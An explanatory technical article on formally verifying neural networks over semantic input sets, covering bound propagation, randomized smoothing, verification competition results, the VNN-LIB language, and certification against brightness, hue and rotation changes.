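# Verifying neural networks over semantic input sets: from pixel boxes to lighting conditions and paraphrases

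## How a neural network is verified over a set of inputs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Unlike testing, which tries inputs one at a time, a proof covers the whole set, including the infinitely many inputs that no dataset contains. The set has usually been a small box around one example, such as all the versions of a photograph in which each pixel shifts by at most a few shades. Few of the changes that people care about, such as fog thickening in front of a camera or a user rewording a request, take this form. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the box with a semantic input set, which groups inputs by what they mean or depict. Their methods reuse existing tools for boxes.

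### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network N, an input set S and a set Q of acceptable outputs. The verifier, which is the program that tries to answer the query, has to establish that

for every x in S, N(x) lies in Q.

S and Q together form the specification. An input in S whose output falls outside Q is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, provides an example. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and picks one of five advisories. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing in. S is then a list of five intervals, each easy to interpret because each input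 is a physical quantity.

A single pixel does not determine what an image shows. Specifying correctness for an animal classifier would therefore require a mathematical definition of which pixel arrays show a dog, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Most specifications for images instead require a weaker property called robustness, which means that the network's answer must not change near an image it classifies correctly. "Near" usually means within a norm ball, the set of all x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, where x̂ is the example image and ε is a small number. The ball is a box if the norm measures the largest change to any coordinate, and round if it measures Euclidean distance. Norm balls are easy to write down for any input, but Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal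 Verification of Homographies*, point out that a ball wide enough to contain the views from a moving camera loses the constraints that define the motion.

### Intervals and a two-pixel example

A basic network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because every step is elementary arithmetic, a program can take a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and compute a range that contains every possible output. This method is called bound propagation. If the range lies inside Q, the property holds.

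The version that takes the least computation uses intervals. For example, suppose a network takes two pixels as input, each anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], and outputs y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The smallest difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and y lies in [0, 0.2].

Now suppose that only brightness can change, and that a single parameter b sets both pixels. Then x₁ = x₂ = b, so the difference is always zero and y is exactly 0. The box is a square, and varying b traces its diagonal. Every positive value of y comes from a point off the diagonal, such as (0.6, 0.4), where one pixel has brightened and the other has darkened, which varying b cannot produce. The requirement that y stay below 0.1 therefore holds for every value of b but fails on the box. A verifier given the box will return a counterexample that is correct but irrelevant to brightness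 changes.

Putting the dial in front of the network as an extra layer that takes b and outputs (b, b) does not tighten the interval bound. Interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each pixel, gets [0.4, 0.6] for both, and arrives at [0, 0.2] again.

### Linear bounds and splitting

The verifier can preserve the link between the pixels by keeping a formula for each neuron instead of only a pair of numbers. In the dial network, the formula for the difference is b − b, which is zero, so the bound on y becomes exact. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a method of this type called CROWN. It encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines, with slopes that adapt to the neuron, and combines the lines into linear bounds on the output.

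For a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u] and may have either sign, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α by a rule of thumb, while a later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*). Substituting these lines backward through the layers leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is trivial to find.

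A small network from Bollig's notes shows how linear bounds improve on intervals and where they still fall short. It computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ (for positive x₂). Over the same square of pixel values, the true maximum is 0.6. Intervals bound ReLU(x₁ − x₂) by 0.2 and x₂ by 0.6, so they bound the output by 0.8. With linear bounds, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, so the output is at most 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which never exceeds 0.7. If the specification requires an output below 0.66, the network satisfies it, but neither calculation proves this.

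The verifier can close this gap by splitting the problem into smaller pieces. Halving the range of each pixel produces four smaller squares, and the worst linear bound among them is 0.65, which is enough to prove the specification. The verifier can also split on the neuron. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU passes its input through and the output is x₁, and elsewhere the ReLU is zero and the output is x₂. The bound is 0.6 in both cases, which is the true value. Branch and bound repeatedly computes bounds, discards the pieces that satisfy the specification, and splits the others.

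A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. Intervals and linear bounds are both sound, since the range they give always contains the true one. They are also incomplete, because they may fail to settle a property that holds, as happened with the bound of 0.7. A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Complete verification of a ReLU network is possible by splitting on its neurons, since each combination of active and inactive neurons leaves a linear function, but every additional neuron can double the number of combinations. Even on modest image classifiers, a complete verifier can run out of time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), one benchmark proposer reports running the leading complete verifier on 60,000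 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and on 14% of the queries for the hardest network.

### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs a rule for every operation in the network, and its bounds tend to loosen as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a route that never looks inside. Start from any classifier f. Define a new classifier g that adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the class that f outputs most often. Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g returns A for every input within Euclidean distance

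r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is about 1.16. With p = 0.6 it shrinks to about 0.13.

The proof is based on the worst classifier f that is consistent with p. Shifting the input by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, which can lower the probability of class A. Cohen and colleagues show that this probability falls most when f divides the space by a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than r. By the same argument, the formula cannot be improved without further knowledge of f, so nothing beyond the Euclidean ball of radius r can be certified. Gaussian noise on pixels therefore yields a norm ball, even if the user wanted to verify a different set of inputs.

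Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so one samples noisy copies of the input and computes a lower confidence bound on p. The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 copies are classified as A, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, so r cannot exceed roughly 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but adds more noise to the input, which lowers accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best setting for radius 0.5 certified 49% of test images and classified 67% correctly without any attack. For radius 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. A radius of 1 allows changing 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels, or one pixel by all 255. The guarantee applies to g, not to f, so anyone relying on it has to deploy the noisy vote, which runs the network many times per answer.

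### Three kinds of guarantee

A proof by bounds or splitting establishes the condition for every member of S without sampling. The remaining sources of error are bugs and rounding.

A smoothing certificate also covers every input in the ball of radius r, but it comes with a confidence level because p is estimated from random noise samples. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure issues a wrong certificate at most once in a thousand runs on average. If the estimate of p is sound, an attacker cannot find a counterexample in the ball, however long they search.

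A statistical certificate bounds the probability of failure, at some confidence level, by counting failures among samples drawn from a chosen distribution over inputs. If 1,000 independent samples contain no failure, the probability of failure is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This does not prove that every input meets the requirement, as the two-pixel network shows. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 0.19 and both pixels are drawn independently and uniformly from [0.4, 0.6]. The requirement fails only in one corner of the square, which covers 0.125% of its area, so 1,000 draws miss that corner about 29% of the time. The 0.3% bound is then correct, but someone who wants a failure can still cause one by choosing (0.6, 0.4). The probability of failure also depends on the distribution, and is zero if the samples come from the brightness dial.

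Verification tools do not always distinguish proof from sampling evidence in their verdicts. SobolBox, an entry in the annual competition for verifiers, samples a network and searches for extreme outputs. If all the outputs it finds satisfy the condition, it reports the property as proved. Its developer calls such verdicts high-confidence but unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 incorrect or unsupported results from SobolBox under the strict rules, and no more than five from any other tool.

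### Competition results and a common language

That competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020 and gives the best picture of current practice. Each instance combines a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In 2025 the organizers ran 25 benchmarks and observed that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026, when it competed against twelve other tools and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, followed with 3,108.

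Splitting accounts for much of this strength. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, completed 544 proofs. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple had results on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks.

The smallest networks, synthetic puzzles built to test the verifiers, have about 100 parameters. ACAS Xu has about 13,000, and the largest network, an image classifier with some 150,000 inputs, has 138 million. The only language networks are sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which receive each sentence as 30 numbers. Most specifications are boxes, even where the intention was semantic. One benchmark concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, but its specification records only the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, so it also includes combinations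 of pixel values that the movement never produces.

High scores do not guarantee soundness either. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, the runner-up of 2025, and one for α,β-CROWN. Some disputes cannot be settled cleanly, because proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers while computers run it with rounding. In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Since 2026 a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set, and a small tolerance applies only to the output. The earlier practice of tolerating slight violations of the input constraints effectively enlarged S, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both have counted as correct.

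Verifiers read specifications in a common language, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on inputs and outputs that together describe a violation of the property, and the verifier looks for an input that satisfies them all. If none exists, the property holds. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and covered one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the language's syntax, number types and meaning, with definitions checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. Anyone who writes a query and accepts reasoning over real numbers must now declare the type "real", which acknowledges that the result may be unsound for the network as it runs. Every benchmark in the main track of 2026 came with a version in the new language.

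The added expressive power matters more for semantic input sets. A query can now refer to several networks and to values inside them, so an author could declare an image generator and a classifier separately and require that the generator's output equal the classifier's input. The brightness dial needs only one assertion, X[0] == X[1]. A particular verifier may not exploit such a constraint, and in 2026 tools fell back on version 1.0 files when they met constructs they did not support. The language also does not specify where the input set comes from. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most applications have no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will actually encounter, and that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

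## What makes an input set semantic, and how to judge one

Small regions around training examples poorly represent the inputs that a network will encounter. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the use of such regions "data as specification" and compare it to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples and fails on new ones. Making the regions larger does not help much, because they soon include many inputs that nobody intended to cover.

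### The case against norm balls

A ball small enough to verify contains few inputs that will ever occur. Geng and colleagues show this on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image is 0.5294 away, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The network misclassifies another image, only 0.2 away from that training image, as an 8. Any ball around the training image that reaches the test image therefore contains a counterexample. The largest radius in the 2021 verifier competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit are further apart than that. Even if a verifier proved the network robust around every training image at that radius, the proofs would cover no test image.

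Part of the gap comes from how distance is measured. Moving a pen stroke sideways by its own width turns some pixels from white to black, so the distance is close to 1, although a reader would hardly notice the change. This does not justify using the norm ball, because it relies on the same measure.

A ball large enough to hold an image taken at night has the opposite problem, because almost all of it is static that no camera would record. Suppose that night reduces every pixel of a daytime photograph to a fifth of its value. A white pixel falls from 1 to 0.2, so a box that contains the night image needs a radius of at least 0.8. Some of these specifications also contradict each other. A box of radius 0.5 or more around any image contains the uniformly grey image in which every pixel equals 0.5. No network can label everything in such a box around a cat as "cat" and everything in such a box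 around a truck as "truck", because it would have to give the grey image both labels.

Intermediate radii have both problems. Geng and colleagues increased the radius from 0.012 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. This multiplies the volume of the box by 10³⁰⁷², and they write that the larger box contains "both garbage and good images".

These arguments rule out norm balls as descriptions of night or handwriting, but not for their original purpose. An attacker who adds faint noise to an image stays inside a small ball by definition, so the ball is the right set for that threat. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) note in *The CAISAR Platform* that local robustness also "remains applicable and well-defined" for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) proposes a replacement for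 local neighbourhoods but still calls them a "fair and effective testbed".

Norm balls also make results comparable. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly throughout the ball. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66% at radius 2/255, compared with 84% accuracy on unchanged images. Another network, trained for radius 8/255, has a certified accuracy of 35% and an accuracy of 57% on unchanged images. Anyone can repeat the measurement on a different network without having to judge whether a picture looks like night.

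These balls surround test images, which partly addresses the complaint about overfitting. A deployer can verify a ball around each new input, whether or not a training image is nearby. However, the deployer does not know the new input's correct label, so the proof shows only that the network's answer is the same throughout the ball.

### Three ways to define the set

A specification can involve meaning without having a semantic input set. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, put the meaning into the output condition instead. One of their specifications requires that

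Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ ε,

where i is the true label, P(j | x) is the probability that the network assigns to label j, and d(i, j) measures how different the two labels are. A hamster and a mouse are close, so confusing them costs little, while confusing a tree with a car costs a lot. The inputs still range over a norm ball, so a proof covers noise and has no bearing on weather.

One way to make the input set itself semantic is to use a rendering function R, which turns an example x̂ and a short list of parameters θ into a new input. The set is

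S = {R(x̂, θ) : θ in Θ},

where Θ is a range of parameter values. The brightness dial of the two-pixel network is a minimal case, and rendered fog works the same way. If the verifier can bound the operations in R, it can treat them as extra layers in front of the network and prove a property for every θ. Smoothing is possible too, with noise on θ instead of on the pixels, provided that two successive changes amount to one change of the same kind. Sampling θ gives a statistical certificate.

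Alternatively, a judge J can decide which inputs belong, so that S = {x : J(x) = yes}. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another network. An equivalence relation such as "means the same as x̂" is a special case with stricter requirements. If a is equivalent to b, then b must be equivalent to a, and if b is also equivalent to c, then a must be equivalent to c. Human judgments of paraphrase may not meet these requirements. They also have no formula that a verifier could analyze, so sampling is the only option. Sampling can support a statistical certificate if someone specifies where the candidate inputs come from.

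A judge that is itself a network does allow a proof. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xie, Kersting and Neider consider a controller f that has to brake at stop signs. They propose training a second network g to detect stop signs and verifying that, for every possible image x,

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

The query encodes both networks as constraints on the same x, which required only minor changes to the existing verifier Marabou. In the experiments, g recognized one class of traffic sign or digit, and f had to agree with it. The networks had three hidden layers of at most 12 neurons, and the traffic signs were 16 by 16 pixels. Marabou proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in all cases but one, which timed out.

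The proof depends on what g recognizes. If g fails to detect snow-covered signs, the input set omits them, and the proof can succeed even if f misses them too. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture. If g outputs "yes" on static, the verifier may return static as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues suggest excluding such inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unlike the training data, so the query can require a small error.

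The third approach replaces the set with a probability distribution D over inputs and bounds the probability that the output is unacceptable. This suits questions about ordinary use, since frequent inputs count for more than rare ones. The natural guarantee is a statistical certificate, because a proof that covers every input D could produce usually has to cover the entire input space. Even a Gaussian centred on one photograph gives some density to every array of pixels.

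### Coverage, validity and tractability

Let M be the set of inputs a person means and S the formal set that represents it. Coverage is how much of M lies in S, and validity is how much of S lies in M. S is tractable if a verifier can answer queries about it in a reasonable time. Nobody has a formula for M, so one has to estimate coverage and validity from samples. For coverage, one can collect real examples of the intended inputs and count how many fall in S. For validity, one can draw members of S and ask people how many they accept as intended inputs.

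If S has full coverage, meaning it contains all of M, a proof over S holds for every intended input, even if S also contains meaningless inputs. Those extra inputs may still prevent a proof, as they did for the square around the brightness dial. If S is valid, meaning it contains only intended inputs, every counterexample is a real failure, but a proof doesn't cover any intended inputs that S misses.

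An input set can contain invalid points even when each input is a physical quantity. Qin and colleagues also study a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum from its horizontal position, height and angular velocity. The end of a rigid pendulum moves on a circle, so a box of horizontal positions and heights contains points that the end can never reach.

Geng and colleagues offer a case in which one can count. They define the input set through the network's own neurons. For each ReLU, they record whether it is active (has a positive input) on each training image of a given digit. If it is active on at least a share δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be active. If it is inactive on at least a share δ, the pattern requires it to be inactive. The other neurons are free. The input set contains every array of pixels that produces this neural activation pattern, however far it is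 from any training image. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern and so shrinks the set, as the counts for the digit 1 show:

| δ | Test images of a 1 in the set (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The set is tractable because the pattern fixes many of the neurons that a complete verifier would otherwise have to split on. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every member of the set as a 1. The set covers 84% of the test images of 1s, while balls around training images covered none. The same δ gives lower coverage for the other digits, down to 71% for the digit 8. With δ = 1, coverage for the digit 1 rises to 99%, but the network no longer classifies every member as a 1.

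Geng and colleagues suggest that the set serves, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That is generous, because the test images are all digits, so the table cannot show how much static follows the pattern. The pattern also comes from the network under test, so if a smudge produces the same pattern as a 1, the smudge is in the set and the proof confirms that the network classifies it as a 1. The proof therefore links the network's inner layers to its output but does not show that either matches how a person would read the image. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives specifications from conventional reference algorithms, so that engineers can check them against domain knowledge and apply them to other networks.

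Combining a pattern with a norm ball shows how much a verification result depends on the choice of input set. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples nearby. After restricting the ball to inputs that follow the pattern for δ = 0.99, they could verify six of the seven at a radius of 0.3, several times the competition's maximum. The same network still misclassifies the old counterexamples, but the restricted set excludes them.

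### From a sentence to a query

The requirement "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" is easy to understand, but verifiers don't accept requirements written as ordinary sentences. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a system that translates such sentences into queries. Several formal sets could represent this sentence, and they fail in different ways.

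The simplest input set for an occluded beak contains one image, with the beak painted grey. Most people would accept that the image shows an occluded beak, and checking it takes a single run of the network. The set is valid and tractable, but its coverage is minimal because real beaks are hidden by leaves, twigs and feeders.

Another choice is to draw a rectangle around the beak and let every pixel inside take any value. This improves coverage, because the set includes every leaf that fits in the rectangle, although a leaf that also hides the eye is still missing. Validity gets worse, because the set now contains static and the beaks of other species. A counterexample might show a finch with a parrot's beak, which is not an occlusion. Tractability also gets worse, because a rectangle of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 colour values that vary over their full range, and wide ranges produce loose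 bounds.

In the system of Elboher and colleagues, a language model first extracts an object and an operation from the sentence, here "bird beak" and "occlude". Grounding DINO, a detector that locates objects from a free-text description, then marks a rectangle in the photograph. If the user rejects the rectangle, the system returns "unknown". Otherwise, a program writes a query requiring N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ made by masking the rectangle in the photograph x. An unmodified verifier then returns "safe" or "unsafe".

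The translation can alter the requirement even when every component works. The instructions to the language model list nine image operations, including "remove" and "add noise", but not "occlude", so the model has to substitute another one. The translation also drops the word "correctly", since the query only checks whether the prediction stays the same. The bird classifier in the experiments is about 75% accurate, so for about a quarter of photographs, a successful proof would show that the classifier keeps giving the wrong answer.

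Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of credit applicants, and judged the results by hand. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini identified the right object in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 100%. Finding the relevant input in the table then only requires looking up a column, and it always succeeded. But in the bird photographs, the detector's best single setting, which used low confidence thresholds, located the object in only 55% of cases. Higher thresholds reduced this to 38% or 23%, depending on how the language model phrased the object.

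In 83% of cases, at least one setting found the right region. A system would reach that figure only if it always chose the right setting, and a person or another method still has to make that choice. The paper doesn't report how often the verifier resolved the resulting queries, so it provides little evidence about whether verification is tractable. It also describes a version for sound recordings but doesn't implement the step that locates sounds.

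The verifier cannot detect a wrong rectangle, because it receives only the network and the query, not the sentence or the beak's location. If the detector marks a twig instead, the verifier may prove that masking the twig leaves the prediction unchanged. That proof would be valid, but it would not establish anything about the beak. Such mistakes may even make a "safe" verdict more likely, since a bird classifier probably depends less on the background than on the beak. Elboher and colleagues write that their framework does not sacrifice soundness, which is true of the step from query to verdict, but nothing guarantees that the query matches the sentence.

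The main safeguard is the user's approval, given one photograph at a time. With the best single setting, a careful user would reject almost half of the rectangles. Approving a rectangle also confirms only where the change happens, not which pixel values the query allows there. A similar mismatch can arise without a language model. Alberti and colleagues point out that many systems rescale their inputs before passing them to the network, and that a specification written for the network alone may not account for this. If it doesn't, the verifier proves a property of different input values from those the specification's writer intended.

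### Whether a certificate implies security

Verifying a query that matches its author's intention may still not protect a system from attack. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that current certificates may amount to "security theater". They mainly argue that a certificate measures the distance from an input to the nearest change of class, which does not depend on the true class. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere. The smoothing formula gives this useless classifier a certificate of radius 0.67σ for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates do not help tell clean inputs from attacked ones.

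That conclusion is too strong if the attacker has a known limit. Suppose an attacker changes an image x to x′, at most ε away. The deployer sees only x′ and certifies a ball around it with a radius larger than ε. Since distance is the same in both directions, x lies in that ball, so the attack has not changed the classifier's answer. If an attack changes the answer, any certificate for x′ must have a radius smaller than the distance between x and x′. The shared answer may still be wrong, as Cullen and colleagues insist, but then it would have been wrong without the attack.

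Certified accuracy takes correctness into account, because the people who measure it know the labels. An attacker limited to changes of 2/255 cannot push the accuracy of the network in Ladner and colleagues' report below 66% on the CIFAR-10 test set.

The objection is stronger against the assumption that attackers respect the limit. A slight rotation changes many pixels by large amounts and can take an image far outside the ball. Attackers can also choose a different norm. Cullen and colleagues show that a Euclidean certificate of radius r on d numbers guarantees robustness to simultaneous changes to all of them only up to r/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, a certified radius of 1 therefore covers changing every value at once by only about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. In both cases the formal set covers the possible attacks poorly, and an attacker has an incentive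 to search for what it omits.

The charge of theatre is that the word "guarantee" will lead deployers to neglect other defences. Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, and answer that complacency could outweigh it. This is plausible, but they present no study of how deployers interpret certificates. They also recommend keeping certificates away from untrusted users, since an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the changes inside it.

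Semantic input sets can include rotations and other changes that norm balls miss, but they may lose the protection for images that arrive already altered. That protection relied on symmetry: if x′ is in the set around x, then x is in the set around x′. A range of rotations to either side has this property, at least approximately, because one can rotate the image back. Adding fog lacks it because the set of foggier versions of a foggy image excludes the clear scene. A proof about the image the camera delivered therefore doesn't establish how the network would have classified the road on a clear day. Painting over a beak is also irreversible. Letting every pixel in the rectangle take any value restores the symmetry, but the set then includes images with the parrot's beak again.

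## Image sets with a few physical parameters

Brightness, rotation and fog each change thousands of pixels at once, but one or two numbers can describe the change. With g as the rendering function, the input set is

{g(x, s) : s in a range},

where x is an example image and s is the setting of one or more dials. A verifier has to follow how every pixel depends on s, which is easy for brightness and hard for rotation. Finding a g that produces realistic images is hardest for fog and darkness.

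### Colour and brightness as extra layers

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, introduced Semantify-NN, which places g in front of the network as additional layers. To change brightness by b and contrast by c, it replaces each pixel value x with

min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1).

The photograph is fixed, so each pixel value x is a constant, and z = (1 + c)x + b is a weighted sum of the two parameters, c and b, plus a constant. Clipping z to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) gives ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). The operation is therefore an ordinary ReLU layer with two inputs, which existing verifiers can handle.

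Hue also fits this scheme, although its effect on the pixels is less direct. Suppose a dial h runs once around the colour wheel from 0 to 6. The red component stays at its maximum until h = 1, falls to its minimum by h = 2, stays there until h = 4, climbs back by h = 5 and then remains at its maximum. This curve has four bends, and each bend takes one ReLU:

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

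Green and blue follow the same curve with a shift. The saturation and lightness of the original pixel supply the constants that scale it.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared these layers with a box that records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the parameter varies. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the box certified an average hue shift of 1.7° out of 360°. The extra layers raised this to 21°, and splitting the range into pieces raised it to 58°. A grid search first found errors at 87° on average. For lightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the certified shift rose from 0.001 to 0.244, and the first errors appeared at 0.263. These averages come from 200 test images and cover misclassification into only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the shift that is safe against every wrong class may be smaller.

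An image has finitely many shifts by whole pixels and finitely many positions for a square patch, so a program can check these changes without computing bounds by running the network on all of them. This took about a second per image. Enumeration can't verify a continuous parameter such as an angle, because a network that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° may still be wrong in between.

### Why rotation is harder

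To rotate an image, software computes each new pixel from a source point in the original image, which usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the most common remedy, averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight. As the angle grows, the source point moves along an arc. Its coordinates depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, the weights are products of two distances, and the formula changes whenever the point enters a new square of four pixels. Over a range of 30°, a single pixel can brighten and darken several times.

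Semantify-NN bounds each of these operations in turn, and the errors in the bounds add up. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, one pass of the verifier certified an average rotation of 0.008°. Mohapatra and colleagues raised this to 10.65° by certifying half a degree at a time and splitting each step into 100 pieces. A grid search found misclassifications at 30.81° on average.

Tighter bounds alone cannot remove the need to split the range of parameters. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when one pass of linear bounds verifies a set of images, it also verifies every blend of them. A blend of an upright digit and the same digit turned by 60° is a double exposure that may look like a different digit. If the network classifies that double exposure differently, no single pass can certify the whole range of angles, even if the network classifies every actual rotation correctly.

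### Bounding a pixel as a function of the angle

DeepG, the system that Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) describe in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, treats the whole path from angle to pixel value as one function. It encloses that function between two straight lines, one below and one above. In their example, the angle φ ranges from 0 to π/4 radians (45°), and a pixel of a handwritten digit has these values at five sampled angles:

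| φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The line that fits most closely under these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is brighter than white, so it is not yet a valid lower bound. DeepG therefore computes a limit on how fast the difference between the line and the curve can change with the angle. Moving away from a checked angle, the difference can grow by at most this rate times the distance, so checking enough angles bounds the difference over the whole range. Here, the line exceeds the curve by at most 0.10. Lowering it by that amount gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

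These lines let the verifier prove much more. For rotations of up to 30° either way, interval bounds certified 7.1% of correctly classified MNIST images and DeepG certified 87.8%. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 0% and 77%. Balunović and colleagues also built a version that applies linear bounds to one operation at a time. It certified 14% of images for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, compared with 90% for DeepG, so most of the benefit comes from bounding the transformation as a whole.

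The share of images that can be certified also depends on how the network was trained. For two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12% of the images with ordinary training and 77% with training on shifted images and images with adversarial noise. The noise helps because the band between a pixel's two lines allows pixel values that no shift would produce, and the proof succeeds only if the network classifies those images correctly too.

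DeepG was slow, partly because it solved an optimization problem for every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reformulated it for graphics processors. They showed that the best line always touches at least one sampled point, so they could find it by applying a short formula to each point. They also replaced the adaptive search for the largest error with a regular grid. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40 seconds. Part of that gain comes from the hardware, since the original ran on an ordinary processor. Both versions certified 98% of the images, which matches the network's accuracy without rotation.

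That result used 1° pieces; with 6° pieces, the same method certified 86%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead encloses each pixel's value between lines made of several segments. This certified 91% with 6° pieces but took 28 seconds per image, so cutting the range more finely was both faster and more precise. Larger images remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the 2026 version certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network that had no special training for rotation.

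### Random dial settings instead of bounds

Smoothing can use random values of a physical parameter, such as brightness, in place of pixel noise. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Its defense classifies many copies of an image at random brightness levels and takes a vote. Brightening by b and then by b′ is the same as brightening by b + b′, so an attacker who changes the brightness only shifts the distribution of the random levels. The radius formula for pixel noise, σΦ⁻¹(p), therefore applies to the brightness change itself.

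For example, if σ = 0.2 and the classifier returns the same class with probability 0.99, the certificate covers every brightness shift of up to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, a shift of 0.47 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 180, far more than the radii certifiable with pixel noise.

The argument depends on brightness changes adding up exactly, and Li and colleagues define the brightness parameter without clipping at white. A real camera clips bright pixels, and darkening the image afterwards does not restore the lost detail. Semantify-NN includes clipping, which requires only one more ReLU per pixel value.

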